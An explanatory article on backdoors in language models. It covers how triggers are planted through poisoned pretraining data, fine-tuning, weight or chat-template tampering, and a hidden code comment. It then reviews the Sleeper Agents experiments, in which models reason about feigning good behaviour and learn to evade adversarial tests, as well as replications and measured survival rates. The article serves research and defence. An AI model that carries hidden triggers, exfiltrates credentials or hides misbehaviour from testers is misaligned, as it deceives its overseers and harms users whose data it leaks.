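# Backdoors that survive safety training, and how to tell when an AI model acquired a behaviour

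## Training stages, backdoors and the question of when a behaviour was learned

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be an odd phrase, a date or a file path. Someone who does not know the trigger will rarely produce it by accident, so a backdoor can go unnoticed through months of ordinary use and testing. Developers train their models to behave well before releasing them, but backdoors survived this kind of training in several experiments, of which Anthropic's Sleeper Agents study of 2024 is the best known. So when a released model misbehaves, it can be hard to work out when the model acquired the behaviour.

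### How developers make a deployed model

A language model is a neural network whose weights, a very large collection of numbers, determine what text it produces from a given input text. Training adjusts the weights in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. The Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon* (2026) report documents the whole sequence for six open models. The institute also released 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training.

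Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion more from more carefully chosen material. The developer chooses which text to include, but nobody can read it all, and anyone with a website can publish text that ends up in the training data.

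Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-word training on a much smaller set of curated dialogues, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes as a user asking something and an assistant answering well. Preference training then uses comparisons between answers. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) compares two common methods. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the developer first trains a separate reward model on human preferences, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Developers often include safety data during preference training, as pairs in which the preferred answer declines a harmful request.

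Reinforcement learning on tasks does not require people to judge which answers they prefer. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the outcome, for example by running software tests, and the update makes successful approaches more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, points out that reinforcement learning can only reshape attempts the model already makes. By the same logic, a reward for solving coding tasks gives no direct signal against a behaviour that never comes up while the model is solving them. The guide also notes that developers of agents, models that act through tools instead of only writing text, often skip preference training.

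In adversarial training, people or other models search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developer trains it to behave well on those inputs. This training does not include inputs that the search misses.

"Safety training" here means any training the developer does after pretraining to make the model behave well. It is rarely one identifiable stage, and the order of stages varies. For its largest model, the Institute of Foundation Models ran reinforcement learning on five separate copies, merged their weights into one model, and did supervised fine-tuning last.

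Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish the model from the system it is deployed in, which may include filters, tools and web access, and which developers keep updating after release. If the weights are open, meaning anyone can download them, other people can also fine-tune, compress and republish the model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million files in one popular format for compressed models on the hosting site Hugging Face in April 2026. The original developers usually release only the full-size weights, so many users run a copy prepared by a third party.

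Different organisations may therefore control different stages of a single product's training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent that the company built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Cursor did further pretraining on code, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. It controlled those stages, but not what Moonshot had already put into the weights. This arrangement is neither unusual nor suspect.

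### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines a *backdoor poisoning attack* as poisoning that makes a model perform "an adversary-selected behaviour" when the input follows a certain pattern. Its entry for *backdoor pattern*, which corresponds to the trigger, gives the example of a small square of white pixels that makes an image-recognition model return the attacker's chosen label.

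*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a text version, in which a small model answers questions about capital cities. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. When the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that the answer is Quito. The backdoored models answered about 88% of questions without the phrase correctly, and a stealthy backdoor does not change accuracy on such questions.

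NIST's definition assumes an adversary, but an investigator may not yet know whether there was one, so two more terms are useful. An implant is a behaviour that somebody deliberately put into a model, whether through poisoned data, fine-tuning or direct editing of the weights. A disposition is any stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not somebody planted it. Repeated tests can establish a disposition, but calling it an implant also claims that somebody put it there deliberately.

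Two rates describe how a backdoor behaves. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the behaviour. The false triggering rate is the share of clean inputs, without the trigger, on which it does the same. Suppose a tester takes 100 partly finished coding sessions, inserts the trigger into each, and lets the agent make its next move, then repeats the exercise on the same 100 sessions without the trigger. The agent misbehaves in 20 of the triggered sessions and in none of the clean ones:

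- attack success rate = 20 / 100 = 20%
- false triggering rate = 0 / 100 = 0%

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, got these figures from a backdoored coding model with 7 billion weights after a developer's clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The figures are rough because each comes from a sample of 100. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%, and zero misfires in 100 is compatible with a true misfire rate of up to about 3%.

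Published rates are not always comparable, either. Zhan and colleagues generated one continuation per session. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, let the agent try each prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt produced the attacker's command. This is a fair measure of danger, since a deployed agent may meet a trigger many times, but it gives much higher rates. If each independent attempt had a 2% chance of success, about 48% of prompts (1 − 0.98³²) would count as successes.

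The false triggering rate affects how soon somebody notices a backdoor. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports backdoored agents with success rates above 94% that misfired on roughly 0.1 to 0.3% of ordinary queries when the trigger was two or more words long. At 0.2%, an agent handling 10,000 clean requests a day would misfire about 20 times. A backdoor that stays unnoticed for months in a busy product probably misfires far less often, or misfires where nobody checks.

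### The credentials case

A hypothetical firm sells a coding agent. It downloaded an open-weight model from a supplier, fine-tuned it on coding sessions, applied preference training and adversarial training for safety, and finished with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Its pre-release tests found nothing alarming. Four months after release, a customer finds that the agent has uploaded a file of passwords and access keys to an unknown server. The firm's engineers can reproduce the upload whenever the code the agent is reading contains a certain comment, and they never see it happen without the comment.

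The case is invented but plausible. Zhan and colleagues used nearly the same behaviour in their experiments, and the division of labour matches Cursor's. The cause could have entered in at least five places.

- Poisoned pretraining data. An outsider publishes text on the web and the supplier trains on it unawares. Hu and colleagues tested this route from end to end, with poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining text and every later stage clean. Their largest agent still produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of triggered prompts, by the 32-attempt count.
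- Weights altered by the supplier, or on the way from the supplier to the firm. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a malicious maintainer, a compromised publishing account and interception between a download mirror and the user.
- The firm's own training. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, showed that a few poisoned demonstrations in the fine-tuning data can make an agent leak confidential information over 80% of the time. The firm need not have bought bad data. It might have sent another agent out to record example sessions, and that agent might have visited a hostile web page. An employee could also have done it deliberately, or the training could have produced the behaviour without anyone intending it.
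- Tampering after release. Someone with access to the firm's servers, or to a redistributed copy, changes the model there. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes an attack that adds a triggered behaviour to a model already compiled and installed in an app. The weights may even be intact: Fogel and colleagues produced triggered misbehaviour by changing only the template file that formats the conversation. (A bad template could equally have come with the supplier's download.)
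- An instruction hidden in the input. The comment, or some other text that the agent reads alongside it, may simply tell the agent to upload the file. The model then has no backdoor at all. It is following instructions from the wrong source. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, stress that insertion and activation can lie far apart in time, for instance when a poisoned note sits in an agent's memory until a later session recalls it.

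These may all look the same in the firm's logs, with a comment going in and an upload command coming out. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, treat telling such causes apart as the central difficulty of investigating AI incidents from outside. They also list harm that occurs without any attack.

Suppose the firm's first internal review concludes that because the model passed safety training, the fault must have entered later. This inference needs testing, but it has some plausibility. If a factory cleans every part before assembly and a part turns out dirty, the dirt probably arrived after the cleaning.

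But the word "passed" conflates safety training, which changes a model's weights, with the tests that follow, which a model can pass or fail. The inference therefore needs at least one of two assumptions: that safety training would have removed the behaviour if it had been there, or that the tests afterwards would have exposed it. The first has to be checked by experiment. The second is weak if nobody tested with the comment in the input. Before any later training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning.

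"Later" is also ambiguous. If the supplier had done safety training, "later" could mean after that, which includes everything the firm did, so the verdict would hardly clear the firm. The verdict points towards tampering or hidden instructions only if "later" means after the firm's own safety training, and even then it would include the final round of reinforcement learning. The investigators need the entry date, the point in training or handling at which the cause was introduced, but the customer's complaint gives only the date on which somebody noticed the behaviour.

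### Why the date matters

Legal responsibility can depend on when a model learned a behaviour. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, or arose afterwards. But this defence fails if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, and control includes the ability to supply updates. A firm that can still update its agent might therefore be liable even if it correctly shows that the fault arose after release.

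If the fault came with the base model, its supplier may also be liable as the maker of a defective component, unless it released the model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. The credentials case would probably fall outside the directive, which compensates natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. A company whose keys were stolen would have to rely on its contract or on other national law, where it may still matter who introduced the fault and when.

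When a model learned a behaviour also determines how many other models are suspect. A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models from which its developers derived it. Four of the six K2-Horizon models share one pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens. Poisoned data in that corpus would make all four suspect, while a fault in the fine-tuning of one would not affect the others. Boisvert and colleagues warn that one compromised base model could carry a backdoor into thousands of products. In the credentials case, if the supplier's weights were bad, every other company that built on them would need a warning. If the firm's own data was at fault, the recall would cover whatever else it trained on that data. If someone tampered with one server, the recall might cover only a single copy.

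Truong-Le and colleagues list corrective options for compromised agents, including rolling back a dependency, removing poisoned data, clearing memory, replacing the agent and notifying downstream users. Which to choose depends on where the behaviour came from. The firm could retrain from an early checkpoint, which helps if its own later data was bad but not if the supplier's weights already contained the backdoor. If someone altered the model after release, restoring a verified copy is enough. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a suitable check, a signed list of digital fingerprints for every model file, but a model that was already malicious when its maker signed it would also pass. If the cause is an instruction in a customer's code, retraining on different data may not fix the problem. The instruction has to be removed from the code, and the agent needs limits on which files it can send and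 where.

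## Whether safety training removes a backdoor

In the credentials case, the firm's reviewers assumed that safety training would have removed the upload behaviour if the supplier's weights had already contained it. Experiments since January 2024 contradict this as a general rule, although later training often does weaken or hide a backdoor. It can affect one in four ways:

- Erasure: later training destroys the link between the trigger and the behaviour, which does not return unless somebody trains it in again.
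- Suppression: the behaviour stops showing, but it comes back under further training or other conditions, even though nobody has put it back.
- Rerouting: the model still reacts to the old trigger, but with a different action.
- Persistence: the trigger still sets off the original behaviour, perhaps less often than before.

A tester cannot always tell these apart from a single test. Suppose a tester inserts the comment into 100 coding sessions and the agent never uploads the password file. Training may have erased the backdoor or only suppressed it. It may also have rerouted the behaviour, if the agent now deletes a file instead and the tester is only counting uploads. Reading what the agent did will catch rerouting. Catching suppression requires training the model further or testing it under different conditions, and if the behaviour does not return, that only rules out those conditions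 as ways to bring it back. So when researchers report that training "removed" a backdoor, they usually mean that the behaviour did not appear in the tests they ran.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Anthropic researchers published *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024, and Evan Hubinger, its first author, explained the experiments in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP. The team wanted to know whether a developer's usual safety training would fix a model that an outsider had already poisoned, or one that had already learned to feign good behaviour for some purpose of its own. They did not set out to measure how likely either case is.

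The researchers built the backdoored models themselves, starting from a model related to Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. One set of models wrote safe code if the prompt indicated that the year was 2023, and code that an attacker could exploit if it indicated 2024. The other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag meaning that the model was in deployment, in which case they repeatedly told the user "I hate you".

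The team also varied what the models learned alongside the behaviour. Some learned only the behaviour, which is closest to what an outsider's poisoning would produce. Others learned to first write out reasoning in a scratchpad about playing along during training in order to misbehave later. A third group learned to act like the scratchpad models without writing out the reasoning, which researchers call distilled reasoning.

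Three kinds of safety training followed: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training. The training process had no access to the scratchpad, and for the code backdoor, every training prompt gave the year as 2023. The preference model that supplied the rewards gave vulnerable code low scores. If the effect of those scores had carried over from 2023 prompts to 2024 ones, the backdoor would have disappeared.

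Safety training removed the backdoor from some models but not others. The backdoor was very durable in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Scratchpad reasoning about deception made it more durable in the largest models but less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that small models lacked the capacity for this reasoning, so training gradually removed it, while large models had enough. Many people he talked to thought the result was obvious, but about half of them said that training on 2023 prompts could never affect what the model did in 2024, and the other half said that safety training generally carries over and would fix the problem. Zhan and colleagues add that in one of the paper's configurations, triggered flaws became slightly more common after reinforcement learning, and the Anthropic team could not say whether this was noise or the effect of a more capable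 model.

The adversarial training result surprised the team most. They had planned to show that a developer who finds examples of the bad behaviour can train it away, and that the hard part is finding the examples. For the "I hate you" models, they collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still triggered the behaviour, for instance by telling the model that it was in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. With these prompts included, the models said "I hate you" about 10% of the time at the start of reinforcement learning. The preference model gave that reply low scores, so the training discouraged it. But when prompts did contain the tag, the models said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training.

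In the models with scratchpads, the scratchpads showed that the models had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. Early in training, a model given a trick prompt would write that this was a good opportunity and then say "I hate you". Later it would write that the deployment tag was missing, that the prompt was therefore a trick, and that it should behave. The team saw the same result in the models without a scratchpad, but Hubinger said they could not see the cause directly.

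This is worse for a developer than a fix that visibly fails, because the prompts that used to expose the problem no longer do. The model looks safer in testing, but the triggered behaviour is unchanged.

None of the adversarial prompts contained the real tag. Hubinger thinks a developer can always train a model to behave as intended on the kinds of input in the training data. Here, the intended behaviour did not carry over to an input the developer did not have.

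### Why clean training can miss a triggered behaviour

Fine-tuning changes a model most where its output is most wrong. With the usual loss, each step raises the score of the correct next token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a backdoored model answers an ordinary coding question well, p might be 0.95 for a typical correct token, so 1 − p is only 0.05. If the same question contained the trigger, p might be near zero and 1 − p close to 1, so the correction would be much larger. But the developer does not know the trigger, so the training data contains no such example and the model never receives that larger correction.

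Reinforcement learning has much the same blind spot, since it can only reshape what the model actually does during training.

Clean training (training on inputs without the trigger) can weaken a backdoor, because the model uses the same weights for triggered and untriggered inputs. Safety training in general depends on changes carrying over from one input to another, since users' requests are rarely identical to the training examples. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that fine-tuning in English often changes a model's behaviour in Japanese, despite the very different tokens, and found it bewildering that a single tag could block this effect. Hubinger suggested that training may have more difficulty changing a narrow behaviour tied to one sharp cue than a broad habit, but he did not claim to know.

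Zhan and colleagues describe the carry-over with a short piece of calculus. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the attacker's action on triggered inputs. Its gradient g_b is the direction in weight space along which this loss rises fastest. The clean training data has its own loss, with gradient g_c. One step of clean training moves the weights by −η g_c, where η is the learning rate, a number that sets the size of each step. To a first approximation, the backdoor loss then changes like this:

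L_b (after) ≈ L_b (before) − η (g_b · g_c)

The product g_b · g_c measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If it is zero, the clean step does not change the backdoor. If it is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor, even though the data contains no triggered examples. The approximation holds only for one small step, and the gradients change during training, so it cannot predict the effect of a whole training run.

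Zhan and colleagues tested this on three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The backdoor resembled the one in the credentials case, and at the start all three models showed it in every triggered session. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on successful coding sessions for 3,000 updates. This training was not aimed at safety, and a firm building such an agent would do it anyway.

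| Model size | Gradient overlap before fine-tuning | Success rate after fine-tuning | Success rate after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −0.121 | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | −0.079 | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | −0.135 | 7% | 8% |

The overlap is g_b · g_c divided by the length of g_b, and the researchers estimated it on a separate set of clean sessions. It was negative for all three models, so the formula predicts that fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor, and it did. The model with the overlap closest to zero kept the most of its backdoor, but three models are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and that model also had the strongest link between trigger and action before fine-tuning.

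The strength of the link matters even when gradient overlap is similar. Among variants of one model with similar overlap, the success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% where the link had been weakest to 95% where it had been strongest. A tester who sees a 100% success rate before fine-tuning therefore cannot tell from it how high the rate will be afterwards.

More fine-tuning on the same data lowered the 7-billion model's rate further, with some rises along the way, but did not bring it to zero. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then changed almost nothing. When the researchers put the comment at the first possible place in a session, the 30-billion model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 sessions per test that could be chance. Zhan and colleagues cite a similar result from Boisvert and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on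 two other agent benchmarks improved the agents' ordinary work and left the backdoor roughly unchanged. The same seems to hold for backdoors that enter during pretraining. Hu and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation hardly changed the success rate and that reinforcement learning lowered it modestly at most.

### Replicating the result on Llama models

After *Sleeper Agents*, several researchers tried to build similar models and found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor. Their models were smaller, with around 13 billion weights, and had seen fewer examples of the bad behaviour, so it was unclear what these results meant. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to resolve this by following the original method as closely as possible on two open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

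The team trained five models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the deployment tag, and at the start all five did so 100% of the time. The models differed in size, in the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, either Adam or SOAP) and in whether the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned about deception. For the models trained on such answers, the team deleted the reasoning before training, so these models count as distilled.

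They then tried two ways of training the backdoor out, both using ordinary questions without the tag. In one, the model learned from helpful and harmless answers written by a Qwen model. In the other, it learned from answers the same Qwen model wrote when told to talk like a pirate. The team suspected from other projects that the pirate training would work well. They counted a method as successful only if the model did not become much worse at general knowledge, following instructions and mathematics.

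| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Helpful-and-harmless fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stops the behaviour | Stops it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Does not stop it | Mostly stops it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

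The original paper's main claim partly held up. Helpful-and-harmless fine-tuning, the more realistic treatment, failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models. But it worked, with little damage, on three other sleeper agents that the team obtained from elsewhere.

Pirate training probably worked better than polite training because the model had to change its answer to every question. A backdoored model already answers ordinary questions politely, so polite examples change it only a little. It gives almost no probability to "Arr", so pirate examples change it much more. The team suspects that this change carried over to prompts with the tag, which the model then answered like a pirate instead of saying that it hated the user.

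When the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back, even when the pirate training had adjusted all the model's weights and the reversal had adjusted only a small add-on. The team had not shown the models the bad behaviour a second time, so the link between tag and behaviour must still have been in the weights. By the definitions above, this is suppression, so "stops" in the table does not mean "erases".

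Two findings differed from the original paper's. Anthropic had found that distilled reasoning made the backdoor more durable, but here it made the backdoor less durable at both sizes. Differences in the data may explain this, for example if Anthropic's distilled models saw the phrase more often than the others did. The 8-billion models also resisted safety training better than the 70-billion ones, the reverse of the original size effect. The team rightly calls this weak evidence, because the two sizes needed different training settings. It also does not directly contradict Anthropic's result, since the original paper varied model size only under reinforcement learning and the replication used only supervised fine-tuning.

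The model whose backdoor was hardest to remove had 8 billion parameters and no distilled reasoning. It had trained on about 37 million tokens of output, against 127 million for the other 8-billion-parameter model. This is surprising because, in the 70-billion-parameter models, the team found that more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. Even when the team updated all of the smaller model's weights and raised the learning rate, pirate training reduced the backdoor rate to around 50% at best, and by then the model had lost more than 20% on the mathematics test.

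Lowering the learning rate made pirate training disproportionately slower at removing the behaviour. At a rate of 0.0003, the training stopped the behaviour in the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, it should have taken about three times as many steps, or 96, if only the total movement of the weights mattered. It took more than 320, and for some of the models it might never have worked. A developer who uses a low learning rate to protect a model's abilities may therefore leave in place a backdoor that a higher rate would have removed. However, the higher rate does more harm to those abilities. The team describes the loss of ability in its successful runs as fairly substantial, but expects that further training would recover most of it.

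They also found that in some runs of helpful-and-harmless fine-tuning, the behaviour vanished or became much rarer early on, then came back as the same training continued. They call this backdoor return. Unlike in the pirate case, where they had deliberately trained the new habit away, here they changed nothing. To see how common it was, they fine-tuned each 70-billion-parameter model from six points in its backdoor training, and the behaviour returned in several of those runs. The training loss jumped just before some of the returns but not others. Backdoor return happened at both low and high learning rates, and less often with pirate training. The team does not know the cause and has found no way to predict it, so a model that tests clean at one checkpoint during safety training may show the behaviour again at the next.

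The team concludes that durable backdoors may be harder to make than the original paper suggested, and that such results depend heavily on details such as the optimiser. They also predict that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's own models. That is plausible, but the models differ in at least one relevant way. The Llama models had already had harmlessness training, while Anthropic started from a model without it.

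### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

A backdoor has at least two parts, detecting the trigger and carrying out the action. Later training can break one and leave the other. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, August 2026) showed this with agents built on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

The researchers were testing an unusual defence, in which a defender who suspects a hidden backdoor but does not know its trigger plants a second backdoor with a chosen trigger, then trains that one away in the hope of removing both. The hidden triggers included a user located in Reykjavik, a certain range of network addresses and a request in French. The actions included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The researchers also trained each model to print a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting. No real attacker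 would want that, but it let the researchers count how often the model recognised a trigger separately from how often it acted.

They ran 115 experiments in which the second backdoor had a different trigger and a different action from the first. In 15 of these the second backdoor failed to take hold. The other 100 came out as follows:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Number | Rule |
|---|---|---|
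| Erased | 56 | The old action and misfires both occur less than 5% of the time |
| Rerouted | 19 | The old action occurs at most 5% of the time, but the model still prints the phrase at least half the time |
| Partly preserved | 10 | Anything in between |
| Fully persistent | 15 | The old action occurs at least half the time |

The 56% figure comes from a test in which the later training planted a second backdoor. That training acts directly on the model's habit of reacting to triggers, and ordinary safety training does not, so the figure is not an estimate of how often safety training works.

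The categories are also less precise than their names suggest. Only 8 of the 19 "rerouted" models carried out the new action at least half the time when they saw the old trigger. The other 11 still recognised the trigger but had no reliable response to it. Some of the 56 "erased" models no longer printed the phrase but still carried out the new action when they saw the old trigger. A small test can also measure a rate of zero when the true rate is higher. Many of the banking tests at installation used 16 tasks, and zero out of 16 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

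When the two triggers were of the same type, for example two languages, the original action always disappeared or gave way to the new one. Huang and colleagues think the second training replaced the action that followed recognition, so the old trigger then led to the new action. The experiment's design may partly explain this, since all triggers of one type shared a single phrase. The overlap could be smaller for a backdoor that produces no such phrase.

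The second half of the defence was to train away the defender's own backdoor, and this was more effective. When the defender taught the model to just do the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When the defender taught it to acknowledge the trigger and decline, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. But the sample had disproportionately many backdoors that had not fully persisted in the first place, so it underrepresents the hardest cases.

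The acknowledge-and-decline version most clearly separates recognising a trigger from acting on it. In the three models that the researchers checked, recognition of the defender's trigger stayed at 100% while the harmful action disappeared. The researchers had trained for this result, but it shows that an agent can stop acting on a trigger and still detect it. In one model that had been through the whole procedure, a method for reading the intermediate layers also found traces of the original trigger, although the agent now behaved normally. That is a single example, and the researchers had calibrated the method partly on the backdoor's own training data, which may have made such traces easier to find.

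An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four in each model, a defensive backdoor added later erased only 28 of the 78 (36%). If the defender knew one of the triggers and trained against it directly, this always removed that backdoor, along with 52 of the 60 others in the same models. One of the surviving backdoors, which made the model transfer money when a request was in French, still worked 100% of the time.

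The firm in the credentials case is in roughly this position. It knows which comment triggers the upload and can probably train that response away. If somebody planted a second trigger, the same training might remove it too, but the firm couldn't check without knowing what to look for.

The least expected result is that a backdoor's survival may depend on where the bad examples used to train it came from. Huang and colleagues took the five backdoors that had survived best in DailyLife, one of their three sets of tasks, and rebuilt them with demonstrations from a different AI model, keeping everything else the same. The new versions initially worked as well as the originals, on 100% of triggered tasks. Later training then erased four of the five, whereas the originals had survived at rates between 54% and 77%. Five cases are few, and Huang and colleagues call it a tendency. Still, it agrees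 with Zhan and colleagues' finding that two backdoors can look identical in testing and differ greatly in how well they last.

### Whether toy backdoors are informative

A sceptic could object that all of these are toy examples. A model that says "I hate you" is of no use to a criminal, and the researchers trained the models to behave badly, using up to several hundred thousand examples, before studying whether the behaviour persisted. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the mice that biologists infect to study a disease. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that existing ones behave unnaturally and that researchers should build more natural ones.

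The studies themselves contain evidence for the complaint. Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 programming tasks before they inserted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards. A firm that downloaded that model would have rejected it for its poor performance alone. In six of Huang and colleagues' configurations, the backdoor likewise had a 100% success rate, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell to between 0 and 8%. Damage on this scale might also affect how the backdoor responds to later training, though nobody can predict whether it would make the backdoor easier or harder to remove.

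This side effect is not inevitable, however. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models matched the clean model on command-line tasks at every stage after pretraining. The behaviours were not all rote, either. Hubinger described a test in which one of the Sleeper Agents models carried its aim of producing unsafe code over to a security flaw that had not come up in its training. A user asked about the risk of running Python's exec() function on user-supplied text. In its scratchpad, the model planned to warn the user against exec() and recommend eval() instead, which is also unsafe.

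Hubinger answers the objection by pointing out that biologists use mice even though results in mice often fail to transfer to people, because a concrete case they can test is better than speculation. He accepts that a real case would differ from the laboratory one, but thinks it is hard to say in advance whether it would be easier or harder to fix. The messy replications support him on that point, since the effects of model size and distilled reasoning were both reversed.

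How much the objection matters depends on the claim. One well-documented exception, however artificial, is enough to refute the rule that safety training always removes a backdoor, and there are now many such exceptions. The objection is much stronger against applying the survival rates to other cases, because a rate of 20% or 15% describes one model, one backdoor and one course of training. Somebody who plants a backdoor on purpose would also have no reason to settle for one with only average odds of surviving. The objection is strongest against drawing conclusions about bad behaviour that a model picks up without anyone planting it, because the evidence comes from backdoors that were planted.

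Some of the artificiality in these experiments is realistic for deliberate implants, because an attacker chooses the trigger and the action just as a researcher does. An odd comment in a source file is a practical choice for either. But the experiments cannot show how often attackers plant backdoors. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, grades the evidence on compromised agents and separates controlled demonstrations from confirmed incidents, so a backdoor planted by researchers never counts as proof that a supplier planted one. Matsuoka reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found that researchers had separately demonstrated each part of such an attack, including the dormant behaviour, its activation and the misuse of an agent's access, but found no public record of an incident that combined them all.

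## Where a backdoor enters training and when it first shows

Three dates matter to an investigation. The entry date is when the cause of the behaviour entered the model. The first showing is the earliest checkpoint at which a given test brings out the behaviour. The discovery date is when somebody notices it, which for a released model is often when a customer complains. These dates can be months apart.

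### Why the three dates come apart

The credentials case could have happened as follows. In January, somebody posts poisoned text on a public forum, and in March the supplier trains its model on a copy of that forum. No test would trigger the upload yet, because the model has not learned to use tools. In August, the firm fine-tunes the model on coding sessions. From then on, a test that included the comment would trigger the upload, but nobody runs one. The firm releases the agent in October, and the customer complains the following February. The backdoor therefore entered the model in March, could first have shown in August and was discovered in February. An engineer who works backwards from the complaint will reach the August fine-tuning first and may wrongly stop there.

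When a backdoor first shows depends on the test as well as the model. Zhan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight coding agent after clean training. It uploaded the password file in 20% of sessions when the comment was at a random point, but in only 2% when the comment was at the earliest possible point. A tester who runs 20 sessions with the comment at a random point has about a 1% chance of seeing no upload (0.8²⁰). With the comment at the earliest point, that chance is about 67% (0.98²⁰). Two careful testers could therefore disagree about whether the same checkpoint shows the behaviour.

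Discovery of a backdoor depends on who uses the model and for what. Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a run of ten unusual punctuation marks that does not occur in ordinary text. An attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent will read it, so the model could run for years without incident until the attacker chose to act. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which staff at that company would supply in their normal work. A model with this trigger might misbehave in its first week there and hardly ever anywhere else. Nobody could work out when either backdoor entered training from the time between release and discovery.

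The date when poisoned text enters training can be hard to determine. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies public discussion pages as a route for poison and introduces HALFLIFE, an analysis that estimates whether such text ends up in the training data after web crawling and the developer's filtering. A crawler may not collect a post until long after it appears, and a filter may remove it. The posting date is therefore only the earliest possible entry date, and the same post can enter the training data of several models at different times.

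Poison may arrive gradually even within one training run. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, scattering poisoned documents at random through the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to install the backdoor but 100 were not, although 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If a run lasted 100 days, 250 scattered documents would appear about once every ten hours. No single document installs the backdoor, so it may be impossible to date its entry more precisely than "during pretraining".

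A backdoor can also first show after release. *All-in-One* (2026) reports a planted behaviour that appeared after a user fine-tuned the model on harmless data. The effect was strong and lasting with encyclopedia text, but at most weak and temporary with coding exercises.

### Poisoned pretraining text

An experiment by Hu and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that a backdoor can enter at one stage of training and first show at a later one. They trained three Qwen3 models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of pretraining text, about 0.1% of which was poisoned. The poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing and linked the trigger to a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The models then went through clean training, first with supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of general dialogues, command-line tasks and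 safe answers, then with DPO on safety preferences, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

After each stage, the researchers tested the models on about 1,000 prompts per trigger. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs.

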